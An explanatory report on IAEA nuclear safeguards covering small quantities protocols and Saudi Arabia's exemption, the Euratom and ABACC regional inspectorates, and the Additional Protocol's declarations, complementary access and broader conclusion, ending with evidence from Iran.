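Abolishing the SQP would also have brought back regular accounting reports and routine inspections. In a country with a few kilograms of shielding, these would have added work and given the IAEA little information. The Board's choice seems sensible for states that really have almost no nuclear material. An IAEA official said in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* that the change in eligibility affected "only a few countries".

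The revised text still relies partly on self-declaration, since only the government knows when it has decided to build a reactor. But the IAEA now gets an initial statement that it can compare with other evidence, and it can send inspectors if the two don't match.

### The states that kept the old text

The Board could stop approving protocols of the old kind, but it could not rewrite those already in force. Each state with an old protocol had to agree to the new text in an exchange of letters with the IAEA or rescind its protocol.

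Palau was the first state to amend its small quantities protocol. The IAEA wrote to it on 9 December 2005, and the change took effect on 15 March 2006, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023). The Holy See took only six days in September 2006. The most likely reason for their speed is that the change required little work. Neither had a nuclear industry, so the initial report would be short, and both have small governments in which few people need to agree. This does not fully explain their speed, because Andorra is also tiny and took more than seven years.

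Some governments delayed because the revised text requires them to find all the nuclear material in the country, report it and be ready to receive inspectors. Officials from several of the 17 states that Mayhew and colleagues studied saw no sense in bringing a safeguards instrument into force if their country could not implement it. Those who did persuade their governments to act on safeguards often argued that the country had nothing to hide. Most also wanted more access to peaceful nuclear technology.

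In October 2005, 76 states had a small quantities protocol (SQP) in force, all with the original text. After Rafael Grossi became IAEA Director General in December 2019, he wrote to the 31 states that still had that text, and eight had amended or rescinded their SQPs by February 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi aims to strengthen non-proliferation regime* (2022). The number of states with the original text fell to 23 by the end of 2022 and 15 by the end of 2024. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that 13 states had the original text and 86 had the revised text on 30 June.

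Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements with the revised text into force, which should have raised the count from 86 to at least 88 by mid-2026, unless other states rescinded theirs. Some states still had the original text in June 2026, when the EU again urged them to update or rescind it, according to EEAS.

The IAEA's May 2023 status list, updated with the changes the agency has announced since, suggests that the 13 states in June 2025 were Barbados, Bhutan, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, Kiribati, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Nauru, Nepal, Samoa, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen. Most are small and have no obvious nuclear ambitions.

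For these states the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion, even the basic one that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. It explains that it has neither an initial report nor the right to verify, and that the states have had many years to change their protocols. In the agency's annual findings, they are therefore in the same position as Equatorial Guinea, which has no agreement in force. The IAEA lacked this evidence from the start, so its earlier conclusions about states with the original text deserve less weight than those about states it could inspect.

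### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia obtained the original text of the small quantities protocol (SQP), which 75 other governments already had, just before the Board withdrew it. The United States, the European Union and Australia had pressed Saudi Arabia to give up the SQP or accept inspections anyway, according to Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections*. Dawn's *US pressing Saudis to accept full N inspection* reported that the EU planned a formal diplomatic appeal in Vienna and Riyadh, though European diplomats conceded that Saudi Arabia had a right to the protocol.

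They had reason to worry, because the IAEA was investigating whether Saudi Arabia had been a customer of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a secret network selling nuclear technology. But the IAEA had found no evidence of clandestine Saudi nuclear work, and Kerr notes that public US intelligence reports did not name the country as seeking weapons. Saudi Arabia signed the agreement on 16 June 2005, the day the Board approved it and three months before the Board changed the rules.

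The Board approved an agreement for the Comoros on the same day, but the Comoros did not sign until December 2005, when only the revised text was available. The two agreements entered into force a week apart in January 2009. Inspectors had the right to visit the Comoros, an island state with no nuclear industry, but not Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia later began building a research reactor in Riyadh and planned two large power reactors. Under the revised text, it would have lost its SQP as soon as it decided to build the first reactor, but the original text let it keep the protocol until nuclear material entered the reactor. The IAEA wrote to the Saudi government in September 2020 asking it to change its protocol, and other states in the region also wanted it to accept fuller safeguards. VOA reported that the crown prince had said for years that his country would develop nuclear weapons if Iran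 did.

The Saudi energy minister announced in September 2023 that the kingdom had decided to rescind the SQP. By then the reactor was nearly complete, and loading its fuel would have ended the exemption anyway, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The government formally requested the rescission in July 2024, and it took effect later that year.

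The government gave up an exemption that was about to expire. The timing suggests that the fuel's expected arrival mattered more than diplomatic pressure, which had achieved little since 2005. The government may also have wanted to reassure the foreign suppliers it needed for its power reactors.

The direct risk from the reactor was small, because a low-power research reactor makes very little plutonium. The more serious problem was that for almost sixteen years the IAEA had no initial report from Saudi Arabia and no right to inspect there under the agreement. Saudi Arabia also lost a chance to prove that it did nothing improper in that time, if that is the case.

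### Did lighter terms bring states in sooner?

The small quantities protocol was meant to help states conclude comprehensive safeguards agreements faster, and it may have done so in some cases. By 2005, 75 states had accepted an agreement with the protocol attached. Some of them might have refused or postponed an agreement without it, but nobody knows how many.

However, the backlog suggests the effect was modest. In September 2002, 28 years after the standard SQP appeared, 47 NPT parties still had no CSA in force. Most had little or nothing to inspect and could presumably have had an SQP. The text that the Board first approved for Equatorial Guinea included the original SQP, but the government never signed that text. Lighter terms can help if a government is put off by the burden of inspections, but they do little to speed up neglected paperwork.

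The 2005 revision is a rough test of whether the burden was the main obstacle, because it made the terms stricter for every state that had not yet signed. If it was, the backlog should have shrunk more slowly afterwards, but it fell from 38 in May 2005 to 18 in June 2010. By May 2023, 20 agreements with the revised text had entered into force, seven of them on the day of signature. Kenya's entered into force ten days after Board approval in September 2009. The IAEA was also campaigning hard in these years, so the figures don't show that stricter terms helped. They do suggest that an initial report and the possibility of an inspection deterred few governments.

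With the 1974 text, the Board therefore gave up a good deal of knowledge for what was probably a small gain in speed. Most of the savings came from suspending routine inspections and regular accounts. In 2005 the Board kept those savings while restoring the initial report and the right to check it, so it could have included both in 1974.

An expiry date would also have helped. The original SQP lasts as long as the state meets its conditions, so a government that does nothing keeps it indefinitely. If each protocol had lapsed after ten years unless both sides renewed it, the IAEA could have refused to renew the original text. Saudi Arabia's exemption would then have expired in January 2019, more than five years before the government gave it up.

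## Regional inspectorates: Euratom and ABACC

The small quantities protocol reduces inspections in states with almost no nuclear material. Several states with large nuclear industries have their own inspectors and obtained a different concession. The IAEA takes those inspectors' work into account when it plans its own.

A regional inspectorate is an inspection body run by a group of states. The two that exist are Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Each is party to an agreement with the IAEA that meets the requirements of Article III of the NPT. Neither replaces the IAEA, which must still ensure that safeguards cover all the nuclear material and checks the regional body's findings with its own measurements.

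The line between a regional inspectorate and national accounting is less obvious. The model text requires the IAEA to verify the findings of each state's accounting system and to take account of how well that system works, and the Euratom agreement uses almost the same words about Euratom. The difference is that a national accounting office answers to the government whose material it counts, while a regional inspectorate answers to several governments, so none of them can direct it alone. The agency that oversees Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone is not a regional inspectorate, because it leaves inspections to the IAEA.

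### Euratom before the NPT

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. According to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), the founders wanted a competitive nuclear industry, American reactors and fuel, and assurance that West Germany's nuclear work would stay peaceful. An early plan would have banned all members from making nuclear weapons, but France insisted on keeping that option.

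Within the civil industry, the treaty gave Euratom stronger powers than the IAEA has. Its inspectors had access to all places, data and people. Euratom dealt directly with plant operators and set their inspection terms without negotiation. It had no exemption for small quantities. If an operator broke the rules, Euratom could withdraw the operator's nuclear material or take over the plant, and it could enforce an inspection through the European Court of Justice.

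But Euratom's task was to make sure that material went to its intended use, which in France could be military. The NPT later required a different check, on whether a non-nuclear-weapon state had diverted material to explosives.

The United States supported Euratom and accepted its inspections, which annoyed the IAEA's first Director General, Sterling Cole. According to Ozga, Cole complained that Washington sorted countries into three groups by how much it trusted them.

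### The dispute over "self-inspection"

In the NPT negotiations, Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members wanted to keep their own inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that this would be self-inspection. It was most worried about West Germany, and Euratom's inspectors came from West Germany and its allies. The Euratom states did not want IAEA inspectors, some of them from communist countries, to learn their industrial secrets or displace Euratom.

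The negotiators settled the dispute with a few words in Article III.4, which lets states conclude their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The article does not mention Euratom. The Soviet Union could point out that every agreement had to be with the IAEA, and the Euratom states could conclude one as a group, with Euratom as a party. The negotiators postponed deciding how much the IAEA would inspect.

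When the Euratom states signed the NPT, they attached the condition that safeguards had to leave the rights and obligations of the states and Euratom unaffected. The preamble of their safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/193, records this condition (reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1973). The five original members without nuclear weapons signed the agreement on 5 April 1973, together with Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the Community.

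The five then took another two years to ratify the NPT, because they needed approval from their parliaments and wanted to join together. Joining one by one could have been awkward, because Euratom's members trade nuclear material in a common market, while Article III.2 limits what parties can supply to states without safeguards. All five joined on 2 May 1975, probably because only parties could take part fully in the treaty's first review conference, which opened in Geneva three days later.

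The five states had eighteen months from 2 May 1975 to bring INFCIRC/193 into force. It took effect on 21 February 1977, more than three months after the deadline of 2 November 1976. The states already had a signed agreement and a working inspectorate when they joined, which suggests that eighteen months was tight for any group that needed several governments to act.

### How Euratom and the IAEA share the work

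Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom collects reports from plant operators, keeps the central accounts and reports changes to the IAEA monthly. The two bodies examine plant designs together and agree in advance how much inspection each plant needs. In normal conditions the agreed amount is a maximum. The IAEA was to watch Euratom's inspectors at work wherever that was enough for its purposes, and to make its own checks where the two bodies had agreed on them or when an urgent, unforeseen need arose. A liaison committee meets at least once a year to deal with problems.

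Having both the IAEA and Euratom carry out inspections turned out to be expensive. Thorstensen and Chitumbo's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes factories where the IAEA either observed Euratom's inspectors or worked beside them in joint teams. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material in Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the total would have been enough. Each body was also developing its own video system.

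On 28 April 1992 Euratom and the IAEA agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Under its main principle, "one job, one person", a single inspector from either body does a task, and quality checks allow both to use the result. At ordinary reactors, for instance, one inspector can make the quarterly visit for both. A Euratom inspector can install or remove a surveillance camera without an IAEA colleague present, because the camera is sealed against tampering and a device records where it has been. Staff from both bodies then review the pictures together in Luxembourg.

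| Place | IAEA inspector-days a year before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A factory making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel | 650 | 330 |
| A second mixed-fuel factory | 410 | 290 |
| All Euratom states without nuclear weapons | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The new approach explains only part of these savings, because two large plants had shut down and the first of the mixed-fuel factories was not fully operating. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were also IAEA safeguards managers reporting on their own organisation's reform. Still, the drop at the German uranium factory is too large to dismiss. By their account, the IAEA continued to meet its own inspection criteria, so the earlier work had evidently involved much duplication.

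Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in June 1992 that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks". In practice the difference can be small, because when a Euratom inspector visits a reactor alone, the IAEA has effectively delegated that visit. But the IAEA still receives the information, can send its own inspectors and reaches its own conclusion, so a mistake or a lie by Euratom would not automatically become the IAEA's finding.

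### What Britain had to replace

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left when it withdrew from the European Union. *BREXATOM* (2019) identifies safeguards as one of the areas that the decision to leave directly affected. Euratom was a party to Britain's existing agreement with the IAEA, and Euratom inspectors checked British civil plants.

Britain needed three replacements for its Euratom arrangements. It put its Office for Nuclear Regulation in charge of a national accounting and inspection system. In 2018 it signed a new voluntary offer agreement and Additional Protocol with the IAEA, and both took effect at the end of 2020. It also negotiated new nuclear trade agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, because the old ones were with Euratom.

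Britain accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, but a non-nuclear-weapon state that left Euratom would breach Article III of the NPT unless it kept comprehensive safeguards in force without a gap. Pooling inspectors saves member states money, but a state that withdraws may have few inspectors of its own.

### How Brazil and Argentina came to inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina built enrichment and reprocessing plants without safeguards, and Brazil's armed forces ran secret nuclear programmes, one of which enriched uranium. Merke writes in *Argentina in a Changing Nuclear Order* that Argentina never took a political decision to build a weapon. Both governments rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and an Argentine ambassador called the treaty the "disarmament of the disarmed".

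Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new civilian presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, which gave each side some idea of what the other was doing but no regular means of checking. In November 1990 the two governments announced a common accounting system and reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. They created ABACC by treaty in July 1991. On 13 December 1991, the day after the treaty took effect, they signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA.

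The Quadripartite Agreement entered into force on 4 March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995 and Brazil in September 1998. Both countries therefore had comprehensive inspections before they joined the treaty that requires them, whereas states usually join first. They evidently objected more to the NPT's unequal treatment of states than to inspection itself.

The IAEA still had to confirm that the existing agreement met Argentina's and Brazil's new duty under Article III of the NPT. It did so through exchanges of letters, which the Board approved for Argentina on 18 March 1997 (IAEA 1997) and for Brazil in 1999. Argentina's confirmation came about seven months after its NPT deadline, but the delay was harmless because inspectors had already been at work for three years.

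The Quadripartite Agreement, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), mostly follows the IAEA's model agreement but covers material in "all nuclear activities", not only peaceful ones. This difference affects submarine fuel, which the model lets a state remove from safeguards for a time. The Quadripartite Agreement instead applies "special procedures" to the fuel while it is in use, though the IAEA cannot demand classified information about the vessel.

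Nobody has yet tested those procedures on a working submarine. Brazil plans to build one, and Grossi said ABACC's importance "will only grow" as a result, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*.

### ABACC at work

ABACC has a governing commission of four people, two from each country, and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians. The two countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. ABACC's part-time inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. Each inspects plants in the other country.

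ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check plant designs | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors called up | 27 Brazilians | 28 Argentines |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took up more than twice as many inspector-days. One reason was a spent fuel transfer at its Angra 2 power plant from April to September, which required inspectors on site almost continuously. ABACC concluded that both countries had kept their commitments.

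In an April 2025 speech, ABACC's secretary, Marco Marzo, said the agency had carried out more than 3,500 inspections since it began, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo, 2025). ABACC carried out most of its inspections with the IAEA. According to ABACC, it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections in 2025. It trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 and hosted the annual meeting of the Quadripartite Agreement's liaison committee on 3 November.

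ABACC has had less success in gaining diplomatic recognition. In August 2025 Argentina and Brazil asked the UN General Assembly to make it an observer. *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025) points out that Euratom already had that status. The Assembly's legal committee ended its discussion that November without taking action, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* (2025). This outcome did not affect inspections.

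### Is a regional inspectorate as good as the IAEA?

Supporters of regional inspection sometimes go further and describe it as equivalent to inspection by the IAEA. Their argument has four premises:

1. The inspectors are independent of the government they inspect.
2. They are as competent as IAEA inspectors.
3. They have the same access.
4. Their governments distrust each other enough to want any cheating found.

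If all four are true, a finding by the regional body should carry as much weight as one by the IAEA.

Euratom has a good claim to independence. Its inspectors are officials of a European institution, and its powers over companies do not depend on the consent of the government concerned. ABACC's position is more mixed. Tropepi and Danese argue that cross-inspection helps to make the results impartial, and an Argentine engineer owes nothing to the Brazilian plant under inspection. But the engineer's government proposed the appointment, and the engineer will return to a job in Argentina's nuclear industry. With two commissioners from each country, ABACC might also struggle to issue a finding against either country.

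Its funding is another weakness. Merke reports that Argentina alone funded ABACC in 2014 and 2015 until Brazil, which was in recession, paid its share in June 2015. Merke found no hostility to ABACC behind the delay. Even so, an inspectorate funded by two states can lose half its income when one of them is short of money.

There is strong evidence that the regional inspectorates are competent. By the mid-1990s Euratom had more than 30 years of experience and its own laboratories and training. ABACC's inspectors have worked in the nuclear industry, and the agency developed a cheaper and less intrusive way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. At the end of 2024 ABACC owned 47 of the 80 safeguards surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil, so the IAEA would have many to replace if ABACC closed.

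Access is the weakest of the four premises for ABACC. Its inspectors check declared plants and material, and it has few ways to find undeclared ones. Argentina and Brazil have not accepted the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA more ways to find them, though the main group of nuclear exporters has treated their regional arrangement as an alternative to the Protocol since 2011. Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members, such as Germany and Italy, have had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004. ABACC may therefore match what the IAEA can do under a comprehensive agreement alone, but not what the IAEA can do in those countries. Grossi made the point tactfully at ABACC's thirtieth anniversary, when he said that the two nuclear programmes had grown and "would benefit from a commensurate safeguards approach", according to the IAEA.

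The most original premise is that mutual suspicion makes neighbours good inspectors. A neighbour has the strongest reason to discover a secret weapons programme, and its engineers may notice things that a more distant visitor would miss. This was plausible for Argentina and Brazil in 1991. But successful inspections reduce suspicion, which weakens the incentive to look for violations. The two countries are now partners, and both want to protect their enrichment technology from outsiders.

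Shared interests can weaken regional inspections even if nobody is dishonest. Two governments may both prefer a lenient reading of the rules, and their inspectors may come to see that reading as normal. The Soviet Union made essentially this complaint about Euratom, and an inspectorate's internal rules cannot fully answer it. Inspections of Brazil's facilities may satisfy Argentina but not a third country that cannot see the evidence.

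The argument therefore justifies relying on a regional inspectorate for much of the routine work, but not accepting its verdict in place of the IAEA's. The Quadripartite Agreement likewise requires ABACC and the IAEA to work jointly where feasible, but each must reach "its own independent conclusions".

Critics also object to the cost of two inspectorates. Some duplication is unavoidable if each is to reach its own conclusions, but the savings of the 1990s show that much of it could be avoided. The IAEA loses little independence by sharing samples and cameras, provided it can choose what to sample and can detect tampering.

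A harder complaint to answer is that the arrangement discriminates against countries with no regional body. This complaint led Japan to demand similar agreements when the IAEA was drafting the model text. The Quadripartite Agreement partly addresses it by requiring the IAEA to treat ABACC no less favourably than other "States and regional systems of verification" of comparable independence and technical effectiveness. Since this standard includes individual states, better treatment depends on the quality of the verification system rather than on belonging to a region, although this still favours countries that can afford a good system.

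### Could other regions copy the model?

Euratom had unusual advantages. It had been inspecting plants for years before the NPT, its members were used to obeying a common authority, and they had the bargaining power of large industrial states. Other IAEA members could accept the arrangement because the IAEA kept the right to make its own measurements.

ABACC began with fewer resources than Euratom but in favourable political conditions. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a nuclear weapon, their programmes were roughly similar in size, and their new civilian governments wanted to control their armed forces and improve relations with each other. They also brought in the IAEA almost at once, so other governments did not have to rely on the two countries' assurances alone for long.

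Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought parts of the Euratom partnership could work elsewhere if the technical skills existed. The politics would be harder in the regions where people most often suggest such a partnership. In the Middle East, reciprocal inspection would require Israel, with its presumed nuclear weapons, to reveal far more than Iran. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January but do not inspect each other's sites, and both would have to exclude their weapons plants from inspection.

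Japan and South Korea have the money, the expertise and some of the mutual wariness. But both already have a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, so a joint inspectorate would give the IAEA little new access. It would mainly reassure the two countries about each other, which might be worth paying for if either began to seriously discuss building a bomb.

Most countries in Africa and Southeast Asia have so little nuclear material that a regional inspectorate would be idle most of the time. A shared accounting office might suit them better. It could prepare initial reports and train officials for governments that lack the staff to do so, and leave inspections to the IAEA.

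## What the Additional Protocol adds

ABACC has few ways to find undeclared plants, and until the 1990s the IAEA had much the same weakness. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) in force from 1972, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported no diversion, while Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does.

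Iraq was able to hide its nuclear weapons program because the IAEA inspected only the facilities and material that a state had declared, as the Arms Control Association explains. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An inspector can check that a declaration is correct by measuring each item listed. Checking that it is complete is harder because there is no list of what is missing, so the inspector has to look for indirect signs, such as unusual purchases, unexplained buildings or traces of uranium where there should be none.

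The CSA also covered undeclared material, but apart from special inspections it gave the IAEA few practical ways to find any, and requesting a special inspection looks like an accusation.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which it hoped to finish in two years. The first part began in January 1996 and used the agency's existing powers to introduce environmental sampling, remote monitoring and unannounced inspections at key measurement points in declared plants. The second part needed new legal authority, so the Board approved a model Additional Protocol (AP), INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997. The aim was to prevent a repeat of what happened in Iraq and North Korea, according to the IAEA (2022).

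### What a state must declare

A CSA is mainly about nuclear material. Under the AP, a state must also describe the research, factories and trade that support a nuclear programme. The main requirements in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) are:

| Subject | What the state reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | Location and description of work the government funds, authorises or controls | 180 days after entry into force, then yearly |
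| Nuclear sites | A map, and the use and contents of each building | As above |
| Manufacture of key equipment | Scale of operations at each location | As above |
| Uranium mines and ore-processing plants | Location, status, capacity and national output | As above |
| Future plans | Approved fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years | As above |
| Exports of specialised equipment and materials | Item, quantity, destination and date | 60 days after the end of each quarter |
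| Imports of the same items | Confirmation of what the exporter reported | 60 days after the IAEA asks |

The yearly updates are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year.

An annex lists 15 manufacturing and construction activities, from making centrifuge parts to building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle highly radioactive material. The list includes making electromagnetic isotope separators, which Iraq had done in secret. The requirement to describe every building on a site also addresses what happened at Tuwaitha.

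The rules are looser for private research. A government must make "every reasonable effort" to report it, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste. Basic science is exempt. The declarations also cover only the fuel cycle, so a state has no duty to report work on a bomb's conventional explosives or electronics.

The Board can amend the annexes that list activities and equipment, and a change takes effect for every state four months later, without the state-by-state consent that the main agreements require. This power covers only the annexes, so the Board cannot use it to give inspectors new rights of access.

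### Where inspectors may go

The AP calls its visits "complementary access". The reason for a visit and the state's room to refuse depend on the place.

| Place | Purpose of the visit | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Check for undeclared material or activity | No alternative allowed |
| Mines, and declared stocks of raw uranium, exempted material or certain waste | As above | No alternative allowed |
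| Decommissioned plants | Confirm that they are out of use | No alternative allowed |
| Declared workshops and research centres outside nuclear sites | Resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other location the IAEA names | Resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | The state must try to offer a nearby location or other means |

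The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice and explain its reasons. During an inspection, inspectors can ask to see another building on the same site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha, this rule would have let inspectors walk from the reactor to a neighbouring laboratory the same day.

When the IAEA has a question about a state's declaration, it must let the state explain before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

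A state can also ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, sensitive nuclear technology or physical security. The state might cover a control panel or keep inspectors away from a particular machine. These limits must still let the IAEA establish whether there is undeclared nuclear work at the location. The model text has no special procedure for settling disputes between the two sides about how much inspectors need to see.

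Environmental sampling is useful because work with uranium and plutonium leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean away. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water, air or vegetation, and a laboratory looks for particles and measures their isotopes. If particles from a supposedly ordinary warehouse contain enriched uranium, the government has to explain them, even if no machinery is left.

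The AP also removes some administrative obstacles. A proposed inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, so the IAEA no longer has to wait for a reply. The state must issue any necessary visa within a month of the request, and the visa must allow multiple entries for at least a year.

The Arms Control Association describes the AP, broadly correctly, as authority to visit any facility, declared or not, to investigate questions about a state's declarations, but the power is more limited than this suggests. Inspectors need a specific question before visiting an undeclared location, and must begin there by taking samples. If the samples do not settle the matter, they may look around and use radiation detectors. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The Board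 must approve the method for wide-area sampling, which might reveal a plant at an unknown location, before inspectors can use it.

### A workshop with no uranium

Suppose an engineering company makes rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside gas centrifuges. Its workshop is on an industrial estate, far from any nuclear site, and has never contained uranium.

| | CSA alone | CSA and AP |
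|---|---|---|
| Must the state declare the workshop? | No | Yes, with the scale of its operations |
| Can inspectors visit? | Only by special inspection, with the state's agreement | Yes, to resolve a question or inconsistency, normally at 24 hours' notice |
| What may they examine? | Depends on what the state accepts | The premises, production and shipping records, radiation readings and environmental samples |
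| Must the state report exports of the tubes? | No | Yes, every quarter |

The CSA largely doesn't cover the workshop because of how it defines a nuclear facility. The definition, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants, separate storage sites for nuclear material and places that regularly use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. The workshop is none of these. The state would have to tell the IAEA about the enrichment plant that used the tubes, but a government building a secret plant would not.

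Under the AP, the state might declare that the workshop made 1,000 tubes last year. If its declared enrichment plant installed 600 and the state exported none, the IAEA could ask what happened to the other 400, which might be spares or rejects. If the answer was unconvincing, inspectors could visit the workshop and compare its production records with its deliveries. This would let the IAEA investigate a possible secret plant before the plant had received any uranium.

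Even if the AP were already in force when the workshop opened in January 2026, the workshop would first appear in the update due on 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later.

If the government left the workshop out of its declaration, the IAEA would need a lead from another source, such as another state's export report. It could then ask for access to take samples. The workshop had never used uranium, so the samples would contain none, but that would not show whether it made centrifuge parts. The inspectors could therefore go on to look around the workshop, though the owner might have removed the machinery while the laboratory analysed the samples.

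Shorter notice would not get inspectors into undeclared sites without wider access rights. A planned US-Saudi nuclear deal would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that Grossi called the deal's inspection provisions "very satisfactory", although they do not include the AP. Inspectors could reach a declared Saudi reactor quickly, but they would still have no ordinary right to visit an undeclared rotor workshop.

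### The broader conclusion

When a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that declared material was diverted and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. It repeats the assessment every year.

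A state without an AP can receive only the narrower finding that its declared material remained in peaceful activities. For 2024, the IAEA gave that finding to 31 states with a CSA but no AP. It gave the same finding to 61 states with an AP because it had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities.

The latest figures are:

| Measure | Number of states |
|---|---|
| CSA and AP both in force, June 2026 | 140 |
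| Broader conclusion for 2025 | 75 |
| CSA and AP in force, but evaluation continuing for 2025 | 63 |

The first figure comes from a Japanese statement to the IAEA's Board, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (Shimizu, 2026), and the other two come from EEAS. The 75 and 63 add up to 138 because Guinea and Somalia did not bring their agreements into force until 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states and India also have APs, but not comprehensive agreements. Another 12 states had signed an AP but not brought it into force by the end of 2025, including Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which all signed in 2005.

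It can therefore take years after an AP enters into force for a state to receive the broader conclusion. Australia's AP entered into force in December 1997, and in 1999 Australia became the first state to receive the conclusion. Japan's entered into force in December 1999, and Japan received the conclusion in 2004. Morocco's entered into force in April 2011, but 2024 was the first year for which the IAEA drew the conclusion.

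A state can also lose the conclusion without doing anything wrong. For 2025, the IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, although the agency found no indications of a proliferation concern there.

#### How the IAEA searches

The IAEA plans its work in states that already have the broader conclusion by mapping "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. One path might start with fuel from a declared reactor and continue in a secret reprocessing plant. Another might use only secret facilities.

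Staff estimate how long each path would take, given the state's industry and expertise. To keep these estimates consistent, the IAEA defined a model undeclared plant with standard processing times, with help from experts from 13 countries and the European Commission, according to its August 2025 report. A path of two years or less is "near term", and one of five years or more is "long term". Staff focus most on short paths and those that use sensitive material, such as separated plutonium.

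Inspectors look for the undeclared steps mainly through complementary access, while staff in Vienna study trade reports, satellite images and other information. By June 2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of this method for 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA can carry out fewer routine inspections in a state with the broader conclusion because it has more evidence that the state has no secret plant for processing diverted material.

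#### How much the conclusion proves

The IAEA cannot search every building in a country, so the broader conclusion is a judgement based on finding no sign of hidden work. Its strength depends on how likely the search would have been to find such work. Suppose the chance that a state had a hidden programme was *p* before the search, and the search had a probability *d* of detecting one. If it found nothing, and never gives a false alarm, then:

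chance that a programme remains hidden = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

If the chance of a secret programme is 5 per cent before a search, a clean result lowers it to about 2.6 per cent when the search would detect a programme half the time, and to about 0.5 per cent when it would detect nine in ten. If inspectors visited only declared sites and had a one in ten chance of noticing a secret programme, a clean result would leave the chance at about 4.5 per cent, and other governments would learn very little from it. These numbers are illustrative. The real chance of detection, *d*, is hard to measure because undetected programmes do not appear in the statistics.

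### Evidence from Iran and elsewhere

Iran provides the clearest evidence that the AP can expose concealment. It signed an AP in December 2003 and never brought it into force, but applied it for a few years from 2016 under a nuclear deal with six major powers. During that time, the IAEA requested access to several places Iran had not declared.

Inspectors visited three sites in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, in 2019 and 2020. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that samples from these sites contained man-made uranium particles (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The IAEA concluded that the three sites had been part of a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material.

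Under a CSA alone, the IAEA would have had to request special inspections at these sites. The AP gave inspectors an ordinary means of access, and they gathered evidence that led to the Board's finding of non-compliance in June 2025.

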